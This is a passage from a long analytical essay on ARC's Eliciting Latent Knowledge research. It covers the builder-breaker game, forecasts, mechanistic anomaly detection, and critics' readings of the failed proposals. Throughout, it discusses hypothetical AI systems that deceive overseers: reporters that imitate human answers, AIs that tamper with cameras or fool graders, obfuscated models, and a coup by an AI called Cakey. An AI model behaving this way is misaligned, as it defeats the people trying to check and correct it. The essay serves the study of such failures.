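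The rules therefore guaranteed that the breaker would beat any strategy that relied only on a reporter's answers, and they let it win other rounds with stories that ARC itself found doubtful. The builder also had no way to prove a final victory, because nobody had fixed which stories were allowed. But a strategy could still have survived. The breaker would have had no reply to a builder who could show that training gives every dishonest reporter a worse score than an honest one, and nothing in the rules excludes such a training method.

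## How did ARC read its own losses?

ARC left open whether the builder could win. When Christiano and colleagues began, they thought the hard core of ELK was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By December 2021, several of their techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the counterexample. They wrote that it was no longer clear "whether there is any fundamental difficulty at all", because the defeats might reflect only technical problems with particular strategies. If there was such a difficulty, they thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

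This conclusion follows from how the nine defeats happened. The breaker needed only a tie to beat the baseline, but to beat the penalty on computation time it had to assume a very large predictor and training questions that were not too hard. ARC counted regularisers like this one as progress because they made the bad reporter's task harder and left fewer situations in which training would select it.

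Removing some of the situations in which a proposal fails is progress towards a worst-case solution, because a builder who keeps doing this may eventually remove them all. We learn less from this about real systems, since the situations that remain could be the common ones. For example, nearly every powerful model might be large enough that translating what it knows is harder than imitating a human.

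The rounds also left ARC with three leads. First, penalties on computation might force a bad reporter to contain a direct translator that someone could extract. Second, combining consistency checks with the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors might produce a plausible attack on the whole problem. Third, ARC could ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers fit the footage because both depend on what happened in the room, whereas a human simulator derives its answers from the footage. ARC expected this lead to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years, but thought having two specific reporters to tell apart would help.

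### The forecasts

Christiano attached numbers to his optimism, and ARC set itself a date:

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2021 | 25–50% that people can find an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | None | ARC has not found one |
| December 2021 | Perhaps 50% that it is possible to solve ELK in the worst case | None | Unresolved |
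| December 2021 | 25% for major progress that qualitatively changes ARC's picture | One year | Probably did not happen |
| December 2021 | ARC is optimistic about significant progress, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why ELK is hard | End of 2022 | Partly met at best |

The earliest forecast, from *My research methodology*, covers more than ELK. It is the chance that people will find a strategy for avoiding egregious misalignment, Christiano's term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, whereas the 50 per cent in the December report is the chance that a solution is possible. Christiano said his confidence came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", one of which was that the project had seemed much harder to him ten years before. He also thought there might be a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights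 were coming and that only empirical work would matter. All the percentages are his own, and his co-authors on the December report held different views.

By the end of 2022, the contest had produced no winning strategy, and ARC had moved almost all its effort to the lead about reasons for consistency. Late that year, Christiano described the new approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* and admitted that ARC still had no adequate notion of the "explanation" it relied on. ARC's thinking had changed, but it is hard to call this major progress when nobody had defined the central concept. ARC also lacked a clear sense of why ELK is hard, although Christiano had some candidate cases.

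A miss on the 25 per cent forecast is only weak evidence against Christiano's judgement. Someone who gives an event a 25 per cent chance expects it not to happen 75 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance. If we had trusted the two equally beforehand, the miss would reduce our trust in the first only from 50 to 44 per cent. ARC's hope for the end of 2022 had no number, but "optimistic" suggests a chance above one half, so falling short of it is stronger evidence of misjudgement. Only a solution, or an argument that there can't be one, would settle the two forecasts without deadlines.

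### What would the work be worth without a solution?

ARC cared about the answer because it saw ELK as the main obstacle in a larger plan. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an AI called Cakey, in a world where the most efficient way to train a very intelligent system is to have it bake cakes and score them out of ten. Cakey eventually stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes as tens for the rest of time. ARC hoped to obtain Cakey's skills without training Cakey:

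1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance make cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Use ELK to connect whatever model of the world those instructions contain to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. Have the assisted person score predicted futures by whether people stay safe and keep their options open.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

ARC thought the second step was much of the difficulty, and that the person would need only very mundane facts about each future. It also expected ELK techniques to help against an AI that behaves well in training and seeks power later, because both problems require a regulariser that favours an honest model over a dishonest one with the same loss.

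A failure to solve ELK would therefore leave a large gap in the plan. ARC still thought the attempt would be useful, and argued this by considering why some people expect alignment to go well in practice. Some of them expect ELK to be easy, perhaps because the baseline will simply work. Knowing how the best strategies could fail helps them decide what to measure in real models. The counterexample to the complexity penalty, for instance, suggests measuring whether translation becomes harder as a predictor grows. The research also produces strategies to try if experiments show that existing methods are failing.

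Others hope to avoid the problem by training only weaker AI systems, using methods such as debate, and then having those systems solve alignment. ARC thought its research would show how far to trust such methods, and when it is unsafe to train a system on the result of a subtask without understanding how that result was reached. ARC thought the research would also clarify what work people were handing over to AI systems that might need close supervision.

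These benefits don't depend on winning the game, but some were hard to get at the time. A year later, Christiano thought working on ELK directly through experiments was a worse research target than the problems raised by ARC's new approach, because hard instances of ELK did not yet arise in existing models.

### Explaining the predictor

The new approach starts from the predictor's forecasts. In forecast images of a diamond, millions of pixels form a specific pattern in which views from several cameras match and the diamond looks like the same stone from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor's weights, the numbers set by training, must produce this pattern. A simple predictor might produce it because it has a built-in assumption that objects persist, while one that models physics might produce it by modeling light that keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms.

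Christiano didn't expect anyone to be able to prove such a thing about a complicated predictor, so ARC looked for a kind of argument weaker than proof. In 2022, ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and described the paper's topic as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. Filan (2023), who interviewed Mark Xu about the paper, explains that it poses the problem of formalizing heuristic mathematical reasoning.

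Mathematicians already reason in this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If we presume that the primality of n and of n + 2 are independent, the chance that both are prime is about

1 / (ln N)²

These chances add up to infinity as N grows, so we should expect infinitely many twin primes, although nobody has proved it. We can correct the estimate by noticing that if n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles it. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter. In a heuristic argument, we presume that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then we revise the estimate.

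ARC hoped to find arguments of this kind about what happens inside a predictor. Such an argument has to explain how the predictor reached its forecast, so matching the training labels, as the human simulator does, would not be enough. But the owner could have an explanation of why a diamond appears on camera and still not know whether the diamond is in the room.

### Is the diamond on camera for the usual reason?

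ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to get from the explanation to the answer. The builder collects cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and finds the explanation for why it appears safe in them. When the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear safe in a new case, the builder checks whether the same explanation applies.

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because the footage looks the same as before. The usual explanation for why the diamond appears on camera no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms did not stay stable. Christiano argues that this holds even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, but here somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything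 looking the same. If a robber left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to say that he hadn't stolen it.

A diamond may look safe for many reasons, and the builder may not know which of them are bad. Christiano's proposal assumes only that the bad reasons explain less than a small share ε of the training cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The builder treats a new case as suspicious if at least one such set fails to explain it.

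Here are two invented datasets, with ε set at 1 per cent:

| Why the diamond looks safe | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.3% |
| The AI stops a robber | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the first dataset, the top two reasons together cover 99.8 per cent of cases, so they might be the only good ones. Neither explains a new case of tampering, so the builder rejects it. The builder accepts a new case in which the AI stops a robber, because every set of reasons that covers at least 99 per cent of cases includes that reason. In the second dataset, quiet days alone cover 99.3 per cent of cases, so the builder rejects a successful defence as well as tampering.

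Christiano saw this as a severe problem, because people want a powerful AI to be able to protect the diamond in new ways. He suggested adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nothing has happened or a defence has succeeded, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond, but after tampering they agree because the robber tampered with each of them. The builder could try to accept any case in which the agreement comes from the diamond. Whether this works depends on the details of the explanations, so ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a definition of an explanation.

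Outsiders have since tested simpler forms of anomaly detection. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that worked well on some tasks but none that worked across all their models and tasks. They thought such methods might already be useful when little is at stake.

### A candidate for the second kind of victory

Even with a perfect definition of an explanation, someone would have to find an explanation for each model. Christiano thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible, by ARC's plan or any other. He had examples in which the explanation was intuitively clear but finding it seemed computationally hard. He called them good candidates for cases where no approach to ELK would work, because gradient descent could not learn the honest reporter even from correct labels.

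This is the closest ARC came in 2022 to Christiano's second way of winning, which was to find a single story of why the problem might be impossible. ARC had not found one in the proposals' losses, because the breaker had relied on several different assumptions.

In the new examples, training can't find the direct translator at all, whereas in the game it could have found it but selected the human simulator instead. If these examples hold up, ARC's assumption that the right incentive would be enough is sometimes false. That would be a reason both to change the problem and to doubt that anyone can solve it. Christiano presented the examples only as candidates, and said that ARC would have to deal with them whichever approach it took.

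### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he reports that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. He gives it about 0 per cent. He concedes that this might sound overconfident, but says that if he raised the number just to be safe, the stakes would oblige him to return to ARC. His colleagues' figure is lower than Christiano's 25 to 50 per cent from 2021, but this doesn't show that Christiano had changed his mind, because the earlier forecast covered any strategy, not just this research plan.

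Matolcsi doubts the plan's underlying principle that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. His most worrying potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, a short statement about grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to hold that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the explanation.

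He worried more about facts that a model has simply learned from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", but nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. ARC has to accept some such facts without explanation. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely whenever we test it", it has explained nothing that matters for safety. Trying to explain too much would also be a problem. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity accounts for both. A search for the best explanation could use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that might deceive people.

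In a second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) asks what counts as the usual reason. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny machines to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never occurred in training. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would accept this and still reject tampering.

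ARC's answer, as Matolcsi understood it, was that tampering is fragile. If the AI has faked two cameras and somebody deletes half its actions, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi replies that an honest AI could fail this test when the robber is the one tampering with the cameras, because with half its actions deleted it would protect only some of them, and the cameras would disagree. He says ARC agreed that this was a weakness and had no solution. Christiano's earlier story about an AI that cuts its own power if anyone changes its actions raises the opposite problem. If half of that AI's actions were deleted, the machine would stand still, and nothing would suggest that the original plan involved tampering.

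Matolcsi had inside knowledge of the research, but he says he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw it and probably misrepresents them in places. ARC recommended his posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

### ARC's replies

In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one ARC researcher said the best case for the research was the more limited goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. The researcher thought achieving this would probably be useful for something, but basically agreed that even this goal was daunting. After more thought, the researcher also conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of facts learned from data.

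In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, wrote a longer reply. ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. According to the reply, ARC has given up that idea and now aims to predict how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than it could by playing out a set of games. Only facts about the outside data can go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. For example, it could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is simple, but not that the model always behaves nicely, because that rule is about as complicated as the model itself.

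The reply also removes the need to decide which parts of a model deserve an explanation. ARC now imagines a family of estimators

Gₘ(X | π)

where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation. A model with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about the same size, which people would build up during training and use for nearly every question about the model. Unimportant details would not have to be in π, because the estimator could work them out by using more computation.

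This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised and would be easier to disprove. It also makes the plan more ambitious, as the reply admits, because it moves the difficulty into the first step, explaining everything a network computes. It does not settle the objections about tiny machines and half-deleted actions, which concern how ARC would use an explanation once it had one.

### Does ARC still play the game?

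The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is one researcher's account of the center's current plan. People would watch a model during training and record each structure that appears in its weights. They would use this record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, even if it had never caused one in a test, and then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

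Much of the work now concerns the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimate made by analysing a computation can be at least as good as one made by running it on random inputs. The researcher explains the difference with the task of estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble the ones checked. The other method gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, on the assumption that the unchecked scores are unrelated and average out to zero.

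ARC's rule is never to assume that behaviour it has not seen resembles behaviour it has seen, an assumption the baseline strategy depended on. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because the algorithm would need information about the structure in their weights. The researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

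The account contains no rounds between a builder and a breaker. ARC's competitions have also changed. In 2022, an entrant's proposal had to withstand any story ARC could think of in which it would fail. In the recent competition, run with the contest host AIcrowd, ARC invites people to improve its estimation algorithms for random networks.

ARC still reasons like the breaker in places. In the game, the breaker beat several proposals by supposing that training had obfuscated the human simulator so that nobody could recognise it. ARC now has the same worry about its own plan. If somebody could scramble a finished network in this way, analysing its weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch the network's structure form during training.

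Anomaly detection, which was supposed to answer the original question about the diamond, is "mostly on the back burner". The researcher cannot say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. The plan still needs a way to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, but ARC has recently spent very little time on this.

The worst case is still ARC's official target. Matolcsi described ARC as committed to it in 2025, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside survey of alignment research, lists it as the case ARC's work targets. But the version of the matching sampling principle that ARC mostly works on concerns average performance over random networks. ARC hopes to extend this to the worst case by describing the structure of an unusual network so well that the network is typical of those that fit the description. According to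 the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, even if ARC succeeds, an aligned AI might still fail to align the systems it builds. ARC offers a way to align AI systems in the current paradigm but promises nothing about later ones.

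## How did critics read the losses?

Critics outside ARC disagreed about what failures like these mean. Some think alignment is as hard as the failures suggest. Others blame the standard that ARC set, and a third group sees the failures as useful but limited evidence. Not all of these critics were writing about the game, but their arguments still bear on how to interpret the losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's method earlier in 2021, before any proposal had lost, and Alex Turner wrote about a different alignment plan.

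### Is alignment simply this hard?

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to Christiano's description of egregious misalignment in *My research methodology* as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". He found this a bizarre way to describe what they both regarded as "the default result of optimizing for almost anything". He thought a newcomer might conclude that a large model trained to please human raters would be safe unless somebody added special code to make it dangerous. In his view, the danger comes automatically with any simple scheme that people could write down today, and avoiding it would take a technology that nobody could yet describe well enough for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to start coding it.

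Christiano changed the sentence because two readers had found it misleading, but he kept his view. He compared misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the user's computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. He thought such a failure may be the default without countermeasures, but that it is still strange and good programmers should be able to prevent it, whatever turns out to be true about compression. He also denied that "our attempts to build useful AI will lead to disaster" follows from "optimising for almost anything leads to disaster".

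Another reader made a similar point about bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, but someone could consistently win money by betting that new bridges will stand, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Yudkowsky answered that this argument relies on "literally anybody anywhere being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall over", and that nobody could do so for AI.

ARC's contest later asked the public for something like that sketch, and no entry won the game. Yudkowsky's view would lead us to expect this, but the result supports his view only a little, because ARC demanded more than a bridge that stands. A bridge that would survive centuries of ordinary weather still loses the game if the breaker can describe a possible storm that would destroy it. Failing to find a strategy that works in the worst case doesn't show that ordinary methods fail in ordinary cases.

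*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. We don't know how hard alignment is, so we might be living in "Adversaria", where it is hard, or in "Basinland", where it is easier. The post treats proofs about the limits of alignment as descriptions of a surface's rough edges, and looks for a safe basin that can exist on the same surface. The breaker's stories describe the rough edges, so a builder could lose to all of them even if the basin were large.

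The losses also had little bearing on the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano thought his greater optimism about new alignment technology might account for 25 to 50 per cent of the total risk. More of the difference came from his belief that "winging it" would probably work for long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. He could still have held that belief even if ARC's failures had convinced him that no worst-case strategy exists.

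Nate Soares, also at MIRI, did write about ELK, and the blogger Scott Alexander quotes him at length in Astral Codex Ten. Soares expects an AI system to take a "sharp left turn", in which it quickly becomes very capable in many areas that its training did not cover. He argues that ELK mostly assumes this problem away.

His first worry is that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human technology came from culture rather than genetic changes. Developers might then find bad behaviour but be unable to train it away in time. He also expects the reporter to lose track of what the system is thinking. He imagines scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learn to decode the visual cortex. Their methods work well up to the primates, but then the animals suddenly invent language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can't interpret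 their thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and people would need a way to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

Part of this falls outside the game. ARC's main report set aside predictors that contain their own learning processes, where abilities that do not come from gradient descent would arise. ARC thought these cases raised real problems, but none that ruled out its approach. It considered aligning a search inside the model to be much like aligning gradient descent outside it, provided that training rewards the model for aligning the search and that an aligned search is nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Soares would presumably reply that a sudden change leaves no time to align the search.

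His objection makes the losses less important, because if a working reporter would leave most of his worries in place, the lack of one gives him little new reason to worry. So the builder's losses didn't make him or Yudkowsky pessimistic. Another reader said a discussion of ELK had made clear how alignment could be fundamentally hard even without deception. The problem itself persuaded that reader, who didn't mention the failed proposals.

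Yudkowsky's claim would be much weaker if someone wrote down a scheme that an engineer could code today and it kept models honest about matters their overseers couldn't check. Soares's claim is harder to test in advance, because it could still be true even if a method worked well right up to the sharp left turn. The clearest evidence against it would be a system that rapidly gained abilities by some route other than gradient descent while a reporter trained beforehand kept giving true answers. If powerful systems kept gaining abilities gradually through ordinary training, that would also be evidence against it, but weaker.

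### Was the standard to blame?

Critics often complain that no real network resembles the models in Christiano's failure stories. Some of these models simulate physics at a low level, and others make logical deductions from a list of axioms. In *My research methodology*, Christiano agrees that a neural network would not learn such a model in practice, and he understands why many people therefore doubt that the stories are useful.

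A commenter raised a similar objection to the Bayes nets in ARC's report. The commenter thought the report unusually well motivated by the standards of mainstream machine learning, but had found little sign that people use gradient descent to learn a Bayes net's nodes and connections. Learning these means choosing among separate structures, whereas gradient descent makes small, continuous adjustments. ARC replied that nobody in its story deliberately trains a Bayes net, because an ordinary neural network happens to do this kind of inference internally. It conceded that this was not particularly realistic, but still expected a method that failed here to fail in messier cases.

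Christiano expected complicated models to do some simple reasoning too, and he had never seen an alignment scheme that worked because a model was complex. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but it seems less likely that every part has that property.

This effect could be large. Suppose each part of a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of having the property. A model with one part then has a 90 per cent chance of having it throughout. With 50 parts, the chance falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, although at least one part almost certainly has the property.

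Which of these matters depends on what the reporter has to do. Complexity makes its task harder if it has to translate everything the predictor knows, but a bigger model might make the task easier if the reporter only has to find a few features that track the diamond. Christiano's argument also doesn't quite fit the game. A method that usually fails on simple models probably won't work on complex ones, but losing the game doesn't show that a method usually fails, because the breaker looks for the hardest simple model it can describe. A builder's method could fail on that model, succeed on most other simple models, and have a good chance of working on a typical complex one.

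*ELK shaving* (2022) calls ELK "an incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space" and suggests that a hundred pages about the worst case are exciting because they let people "make progress" and have very nuanced discussions. It also asks how trusting the reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive you. Commenters replied that the system wasn't so elaborate, and that much of ELK was an attempt to get past the limitations of debate and amplification. The post may explain why researchers enjoyed the game, but it doesn't show that any counterexample is wrong.

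Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a more detailed argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He criticises a common plan in which developers find a loss function that captures what they want very closely, then train an AI to care only about optimising it. Turner thinks this would set the AI against the grader that scores its plans. For example, an AI that cares only about the grader's estimate of how many diamonds it will make doesn't care about the diamonds themselves, so it will look for plans that fool the grader. He is 95 per cent confident that such plans will exist for any grader of this kind.

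This matters for ELK because, in ARC's larger plan, a reporter would help people grade predicted futures. Christiano told Turner, in comments on a draft, that the reward need not capture exactly what people want, as long as the AI can't predict where the reward and people's real interests differ in the situations it can reach. That requirement is easier to meet, but the predictor in the SmartVault doesn't meet it, because it can predict when a false picture will persuade people that the diamond is safe.

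Turner prefers to think of the training loss as a chisel, which shapes the AI but doesn't have to look like the finished statue. In one of his examples, which resembles the SmartVault, he trains an AI to reach a gold coin at the end of a maze. He watches through one-way glass and presses a button to reward the AI when it seems to have succeeded. An AI could trick him by replacing the window with a screen that shows a convincing video. But if training has produced an AI that reliably goes for gold coins, that AI isn't trying to get him to press the button, so it doesn't matter that someone could fool him.

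Turner tests this example in an imagined conversation with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who later confirmed that it represented him reasonably well. The imagined Hubinger agrees, provided training has produced an AI that wants gold coins. He expects a real trainer to need more data to rule out an AI that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

The breaker would attack the same assumption. An AI that wants Turner to believe it has reached the coin earns the same rewards as one that wants the coin, as long as he can't be fooled during training. Turner's example explains why an imperfect reward might do no harm, but it doesn't show which AI he would get. He thinks researchers should find out by studying how training shapes a model. Under ARC's rules, the strategy has already lost because he might get the wrong one.

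Another critic argued similarly about ELK that people could reward a model for honesty, get most of the rewards right, and end up with a model that has learned to report what it knows. The critic asked how our existing knowledge rules this out. Neither that knowledge nor ARC's counterexamples do so. The counterexamples describe another possible result of the same training, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough to reject the method.

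Turner also explains why repeated failure might not be evidence that alignment is hard. Researchers have found no loss function that safely captures even a simple task, such as copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. This could be because the task is difficult or because the whole approach is mistaken. If the approach is mistaken, he writes, the failures "don't discriminate" between a world where it is easy to shape an AI through training and one where it is hard.

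We can apply this reasoning to ELK with some invented numbers. Take three possibilities that seem equally likely at first, and suppose that if ELK is solvable, there was a 50 per cent chance that the breaker would still win every round:

| Possibility | Before the losses | Chance that the breaker wins every round | After the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK has a worst-case solution | 33% | 50% | 20% |
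| It has none, and ordinary training usually produces dishonest models | 33% | 100% | 40% |
| It has none, but ordinary training usually produces honest models | 33% | 100% | 40% |

The losses make a worst-case solution less likely and raise the probability of the other two possibilities by the same amount. Yudkowsky and Turner disagree roughly about which of those two is true, so more rounds of the game would not help settle their disagreement.

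Turner's essay also quotes Quintin Pope, who believes alignment is a "few-cruxed" problem, meaning that a few wrong assumptions can block almost all progress. We can therefore infer almost nothing from past effort, in his view, about how much work will remain once people drop those assumptions. His example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. People thought of many ingenious reasons why aliens might be hiding or extinct, but Pope thinks the answer was that they had calculated the expected number of civilisations in the wrong way.

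The contest might fit this pattern, because a shared mistake could explain the convergence that the Alignment Research Center noticed among the entries. But the same could be true of any unsolved problem, even one with no solution, so a critic must also identify the mistake. Pope questions the assumptions that people form their values through a complex process and that developers should try to prevent an AI from learning values that differ from its reward. He and Turner think people themselves learned values that differ from their reward. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, is acting on values that earlier rewards helped to form, not maximising the output of his brain's reward system.

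This is evidence that imperfect rewards can produce values we approve of. It is weaker evidence about ELK, where the question is whether a model reports what it knows when it may know far more than anyone who rewards it.

Both men described what might change their minds. Pope thought researchers should turn to other methods if his preferred way of instilling values proved impossible after much exploration. Turner said in 2022 that he would become more pessimistic about his own project if it produced no new, experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. For ELK, the strongest evidence against blaming the standard would be human simulators that arose without anybody trying to create them. A model trained on correct answers to easy questions would repeat human mistakes on hard ones, even though its internal computation tracked the truth. If this happened regularly in ordinary training,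 nobody could dismiss the breaker's basic story as a product of ARC's rules.

### How much can worst-case failures tell us?

Someone can take the breaker's stories seriously without expecting them to come true. Buck Shlegeris, whom ARC thanked for his comments on its report, explains how in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The post, which is about alignment research in general, argues that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. Shlegeris wrote it after noticing that he had been making this mistake himself.

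People should assume the worst when something is optimising against them. If an unaligned AI proposes actions to ten clever reviewers, it will look for harmful actions that would get past them, so it doesn't help that such actions are rare. Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't optimise for danger, so the risk in training depends on how common dangerous models are. If half the models it might find are safe, there is a 50 per cent chance of getting a safe one.

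The SmartVault involves both. Gradient descent selects the reporter, and nothing deliberately steers it towards the human simulator. If training had a 1 per cent chance of producing a dishonest reporter, the owner might accept that risk. But the search for plans favours any plan that gets a high rating. Suppose that one plan in a billion fools the reporter. A search through ten billion plans would find about ten of them, and would choose one if its faked scene looked better than any real outcome. So the owner has good reason to demand a reporter that almost no plan can fool. ARC's decision to reject a training strategy because a bad reporter is possible needs a different justification.

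Shlegeris draws an analogy with cryptography. When cryptographers invented ways to communicate privately, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this usually isn't true, but a method that works under this assumption also works when fewer people are listening. If no method works, cryptographers learn that they need another way to stop people from reading the messages. He suggests that alignment researchers who reason like this should admit that their assumptions are surprisingly pessimistic, and say that nobody has yet convinced them that the assumptions make the problem impossible. On this view, the builder's losses show which assumptions make the known strategies fail, but not how often those assumptions hold.

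Researchers might also work on bad cases because their work would make the most difference there. Shlegeris imagines that the chance of success, P, is a logistic function of how far progress in alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The slope of this curve is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 per cent, so a little progress helps about 25 times as much at 50 per cent. Someone who expects alignment to go well should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than they expect. They could spend years on the breaker's stories while believing that most of them will never happen.

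Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten presents ARC's position similarly. He warns that many of the breaker's objections will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and says ARC admits this. ARC wants to be ready for a superintelligence with options that people can't imagine, where the slightest failure could be fatal. It may not be able to get a mathematical proof, so it would at least like to increase the number of pessimistic assumptions that have to hold before a strategy fails.

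By this measure, some losses are much better than others, though a tally of wins and losses doesn't show it. Suppose each assumption has an independent 50 per cent chance of being true. A strategy that fails under one assumption then has a 50 per cent chance of failing, while a strategy that fails only if four assumptions are all true has a chance of about 6 per cent. But ARC never gave its assumptions probabilities, the assumptions are probably not independent, and the breaker may have several ways to defeat the same strategy.

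Alexander also quotes an April 2022 note by Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ARC report. Xu wrote that after about nine months of work, ARC felt it had mostly ruled out that ELK was an easy problem with a "simple trick" for a solution, but did not think it had found a core obstruction. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case.

Readers who later reviewed the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its report found it valuable even though the problem remained unsolved. One, who had entered the contest, benefited most from seeing how the builder and breaker worked and from having to think through why a training strategy might produce a dishonest model. Another believed that ELK was still an open problem, but thought that so much attention to a single problem had given people a better idea of how quickly the field makes progress, "and what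 it looks like (or doesn't look like)". Rohin Shah was "super on board" with Christiano's method in early discussions of it, but that was before the game, so his praise is not a judgement on its result.

These critics see the losses as useful but limited evidence. The losses would be stronger evidence if someone combined the breaker's separate stories into a single case that defeats every strategy. They would be less useful if the assumptions behind them had no connection with real models. One way to test for that connection would be to see whether engineers who have studied the game are better than others at predicting which training methods will fail.

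## Has later work borne out the breaker's stories?

A counterexample defeats one strategy and any others that fail in the same way, while an impossibility proof covers every strategy of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet. For about two thousand years, people proposed ways to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and straightedge, and finding the mistake in one construction didn't rule out the next. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no such construction works for every angle. But his proof covers only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and the ancient Greeks already knew how to trisect an angle with a straightedge that has two marks on it.

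ARC's breaker produced only counterexamples. Since then, a few people have tried to prove something more general about ELK, and others have looked in trained models for the failures the breaker described. As with Wantzel's theorem, we have to check which methods any theorem about ELK covers.

### ELK as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues thought the field lacked a precise framework for ELK, so they built one from causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, and diamonds stand for its utility, which is the reward it receives. Circles still stand for facts about the world. An arrow from a variable into a square means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

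In their diagram of a model that reads weather reports, three circles represent the measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and a fourth represents sunshine, which influences all three. Arrows run from the measurements to the square where the model chooses its answer. The reward can depend on the answer and the measurements, but not directly on sunshine, because nobody recorded it.

Replacing the rule for one of the diagram's variables can also represent a change in circumstances. For example, the average temperature might be 20°C instead of 10°C in a hotter country, or a wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every such change. If its reward depends on the real wind, such an agent ignores the jammed gauge and works out what it can about the wind from the other readings.

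To define honesty, they use one diagram for the world and another for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

P_A(Y = y | what the agent sees) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent sees)

where P_A is the probability in the agent's own model. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, and a truthful answer is one that is correct. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99 per cent success rate will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding the truth, as long as they knew the truth themselves.

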